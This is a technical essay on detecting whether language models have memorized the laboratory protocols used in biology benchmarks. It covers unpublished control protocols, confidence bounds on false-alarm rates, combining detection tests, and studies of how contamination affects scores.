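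### Other ways to get answers that aren't online

A test can also use public protocols if the answers are private, as with the planted errors in LABBench2. But a model that remembers the original protocol still has an advantage.

BenchBench-Protocol, released in August 2026, uses as its answers the changes that scientists made to published protocols in the laboratory. The test also gave models internet access so they could look up reagents or related methods. This is realistic, but with internet access, keeping the answers out of the training data isn't enough. If the scientists later publish their adapted protocol, a model could find it by searching, and its score would then partly reflect copying.

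The source protocols for ProtocolQA Open-Ended are public, so when OpenAI lets a model browse during the test, it blocks a list of websites, uses a classifier to flag possible cheating and has people review every flagged attempt. A blocklist works only for pages someone thought to list, and a popular protocol can have copies on several sites.

OpenAI has since also started to collect unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which uses 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis.

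| Test | What isn't public | How memory could still help |
|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | The protocol and the answer | Unchanged steps from a publication, or common advice |
| LABBench2 | The planted error | Comparing the text with a remembered original |
| BenchBench-Protocol | The scientists' changes | Remembering how others adapted similar protocols |
| Bio-Probe | The result of the experiment | Remembering similar experiments |

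Bio-Probe's answers are private now, but its results will probably appear in papers and may then enter the training data of later models. A protocol that is kept in a laboratory notebook stays out of training data longer, and the protocol matters more than the question when testing for memorization.

### Using unpublished protocols to set a threshold

If a tester runs all four detection tests on 52 unpublished protocols, every positive result is a false alarm, because the model can't have memorized these texts.

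| Detection test | What to do with each unpublished protocol | What counts as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Ask the model for the procedure by name and compare its output with the unpublished text | Overlap above the cutoff |
| Prefix completion | Give the model the opening and let it continue | A continuation that matches the real one |
| Membership inference | Compute the score from the model's token probabilities | A score in the range that the tester treats as training text |
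| Changed quantity | Change an unusual value in the supplied text and ask a question that depends on it | An answer that uses the original value |

OpenAI has said that TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, the point at which a test stops separating good models from better ones, and that it may retire the test. As long as the protocols remain unpublished, they would be just as useful afterwards for measuring false alarms, because that doesn't involve the questions or their difficulty. OpenAI is best placed to do this because it has both the protocols and the token probabilities. An outside laboratory could use its own notebooks, but should check whether a commercial service trains on submitted text. If it does, the protocols are no longer a valid comparison group for the provider's next model.

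A small comparison group can't establish a very low false positive rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n independent protocols is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p for which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Comparison protocols, with no false alarms | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% |
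| 26 | 10.9% |
| 52 | 5.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Even if the test raises no false alarms on the 52 protocols, it could still wrongly flag as many as one unseen protocol in 18. One false alarm would raise that upper bound to 8.8%.

These bounds also apply if the tester sets the cutoff just above the highest score among the comparison protocols. The ranking method for prefix completion would give such a cutoff a false positive rate of at most 1/53, or 1.9%, but that is an average over many repetitions with different comparison groups. The 5.6% bound is higher because it allows for the chance that the tester's one comparison group has unusually low scores.

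The bounds don't hold if the tester also uses the 52 protocols to choose settings, for example by trying several prefix lengths and keeping the one with the fewest false alarms. The usual remedy is to choose the settings on half of the protocols and count false alarms on the other half. That leaves 26 protocols for the count, so the bound is 10.9% at best.

Related protocols weaken the evidence further. If 13 scientists each contributed four protocols, and each scientist's four always passed or failed together because they shared steps and phrasing, the 52 protocols would provide only as much evidence as 13 independent ones. With no false alarms, the upper bound on the false alarm rate would then be 20.6%.

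### Matching the comparison protocols

A false positive rate measured on one type of protocol may not hold for another. As with the overlap baseline, the comparison protocols should describe the same technique as the protocol suspected of being memorized, because protocols for unrelated procedures would make the rate look too low.

Matching by technique leaves few protocols to compare when the collection is small. TroubleshootingBench covers several fields, so perhaps four of its 52 protocols include a DNA precipitation. If none of the four produced a false alarm, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would still be 52.7%, which is nearly useless. The tester could instead compare single steps, since precipitation, washing and spinning occur in many longer procedures. The tester would then count false alarms per step and would have to treat steps from the same protocol as related.

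The published and unpublished protocols need to be matched for length because a longer protocol has more steps that could produce a false match. If each step has a 2% chance of a false match and the tester flags any protocol with at least one match, a 10-step protocol has an 18% chance of a false alarm and a 40-step protocol has a 55% chance. Length also matters for a membership score that averages over all tokens, because the average varies more in a short text. Short protocols therefore produce more extreme scores in both directions.

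Matching by date is less obvious for unpublished protocols, because a scientist might write down in 2025 a method that the laboratory has used since 1998. The date confound in membership inference depends on the age of the kits, instruments and phrases in the text, so this protocol should be matched with published ones from the late 1990s. A protocol written in the same week but built around a kit released last year should be matched with recent ones.

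Layout also affects the comparison. TroubleshootingBench required precise steps, equipment and reagents, while people who post protocols online often leave things out and follow the website's template. The tester can put the unpublished protocols into that template. This is better than rewriting the published protocols to match the unpublished ones, which could hide the wording that the model had memorized.

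### From a flag to a probability

To interpret a flag, the tester also needs to know how often the test flags real members. The following example uses invented rates for two tests and starts from even odds of membership.

| | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Flags among members | 60% | 30% |
| Flags among non-members | 20% | 2% |
| Factor for a flag | 3 | 15 |
| Probability of membership after a flag | 75% | 94% |
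| Probability of membership with no flag | 33% | 42% |

The strict test misses 70% of members, but a flag from it is much stronger evidence that a protocol is a member than a flag from the lenient test. When a protocol isn't flagged, the lenient test gives somewhat better evidence that it isn't a member, though neither test shows this convincingly.

The 94% probability depends heavily on the 2% false alarm rate. If the 2% comes from one false alarm among 52 protocols, the true rate could be 8.8%. The factor would then be 3.4 instead of 15, and the probability would be 77%, barely higher than for the lenient test. Readers can't see this uncertainty from the 94% alone, so the report should give the number of comparison protocols next to it.

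The result also depends on the starting odds. For an old protocol with copies on several websites, even odds or better may well be reasonable. For a page posted shortly before the model's training cutoff, 10% might be more reasonable, and a flag from the strict test would then raise the probability to 62.5%.

The rate among members is harder to measure because the tester has to know that the protocols were in the training data. If the training data is public, the tester can search it. For a commercial model, usually only the developer can confirm membership. Outsiders have to assume that widely copied protocols are members, which probably makes the test look more sensitive than it is for a protocol that appears on only one page.

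### When two tests agree

When both tests flag the same protocol, multiplying their factors is correct only if the tests make their errors independently, both among members and among non-members. The product is 45, which would then raise a probability of 50% to almost 98%.

Boilerplate makes this unlikely, because a protocol made of standard steps can trigger the overlap test, the completion probe and a loss cutoff at once.

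If the lenient test flags every protocol that the strict test flags, both tests flag 30% of members and 2% of non-members. The combined factor is then 30/2, or 15, the same as for the strict test alone, so the second flag adds no evidence. It can even count slightly against memorization. If boilerplate makes both tests flag the same 2% of non-members, but their results are independent among members, both flag only 18% of members. The factor then falls to 9, because the lenient test flags all of the strict test's false positives but only some of its true positives.

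The tester should count how many comparison protocols trigger both tests and use that joint rate, but a small comparison group also limits this estimate. Independent tests with these rates would both flag a non-member 0.4% of the time. Showing that the joint rate is that low would take about 750 comparison protocols, even if none triggered both tests. With 52 protocols and no joint false alarms, the tester can only say that the rate is probably below 5.6%.

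Counting any flag as a positive result has the opposite problem. Four independent tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, will flag 18.5% of non-members at least once. A tester who runs all four and reports only the one that raised a flag makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Agreement between two tests is stronger evidence of memorization when boilerplate can't explain both results. For example, a model might complete a passage with the source's typing error and, in a separate trial, change a 45-minute spin back to the source's unusual 28 minutes. Neither result would be expected from standard practice. Finding the same typing error with an overlap test and then with a completion probe adds less evidence, because the second test mostly repeats the first observation.

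### What exposure does to a score

A tester who is sure that a model trained on a protocol, or on the questions about it, still doesn't know how far to discount the model's score. The right discount depends on how often the material appeared in training, how much other text the model trained on and how long the answers are.

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025) trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on up to 40 billion tokens, repeated benchmark questions up to 144 times in the data, and compared scores on questions the models had and hadn't seen. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla study found to make the best use of computing power, even a few exposures raised scores. With more than five times as much data, models could forget questions they had seen 144 times. Further training of OLMo 7B, a larger open model, gave similar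 results.

The researchers also looked at weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step and so erases the effect of early examples. Models forgot examples faster than they would from weight decay alone. The researchers estimated from published training settings that many large models, including Llama 3 405B, had forgotten the data from the start of their training.

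Contamination can still be harmful in large models. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce most of a Harry Potter book even though it trained on over 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the Chinchilla ratio. Copies and quotations of the book probably appeared frequently throughout training. The same may be true of a kit manual, while a page from one laboratory's website is more likely to appear once and be forgotten.

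Most research on contamination has used multiple-choice questions, which need only a very short answer. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) examines longer answers. The researchers trained models of several sizes on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of competition problems with written solutions. Scores rose with the number of copies and with model size. A single copy lowered the test loss below the minimum that the researchers' scaling formula predicted for any amount of training on uncontaminated data.

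More training on fresh text weakened the effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems could raise or lower the test score, depending on how many copies of the test the model had already seen. A tester who checks only the finished model may therefore see the combined result of effects that partly cancel out.

If a model recalls each token with a probability of 0.99, its chance of reproducing an answer word for word from memory falls exponentially with length, from 82% for a 20-token answer to 0.16% for a 641-token protocol, the average length in *BioPlanner*. Exposure to test items should therefore help most on the original multiple-choice ProtocolQA, less on the short answers of the open-ended version and least when a model has to recite a whole protocol. The differences may be smaller in practice, because a fix such as "use 2.5 volumes of ethanol" doesn't need exact wording,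 and a model that writes a whole protocol can earn partial credit for the steps it remembers.

Both studies put the test questions themselves into the training data. With protocols, it is probably more common for a model to have seen the source protocol but not the question, and that could help it much less. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment, which would train otherwise identical models with and without a set of source protocols and give both the same troubleshooting questions.

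The MATH experiments suggest a check that takes less work. Contamination helped less at high sampling temperatures, where the model more often picks a token other than the most likely one, because one wrong token can ruin a recited solution. A developer could run both of OpenAI's protocol tests at several temperatures. If scores fell much faster on the published protocols than on the unpublished ones, memorization would be a possible reason. A constant difference in difficulty between the tests would matter less because each test's scores would be compared with its own scores at other temperatures, although harder questions might also be more sensitive to random errors.
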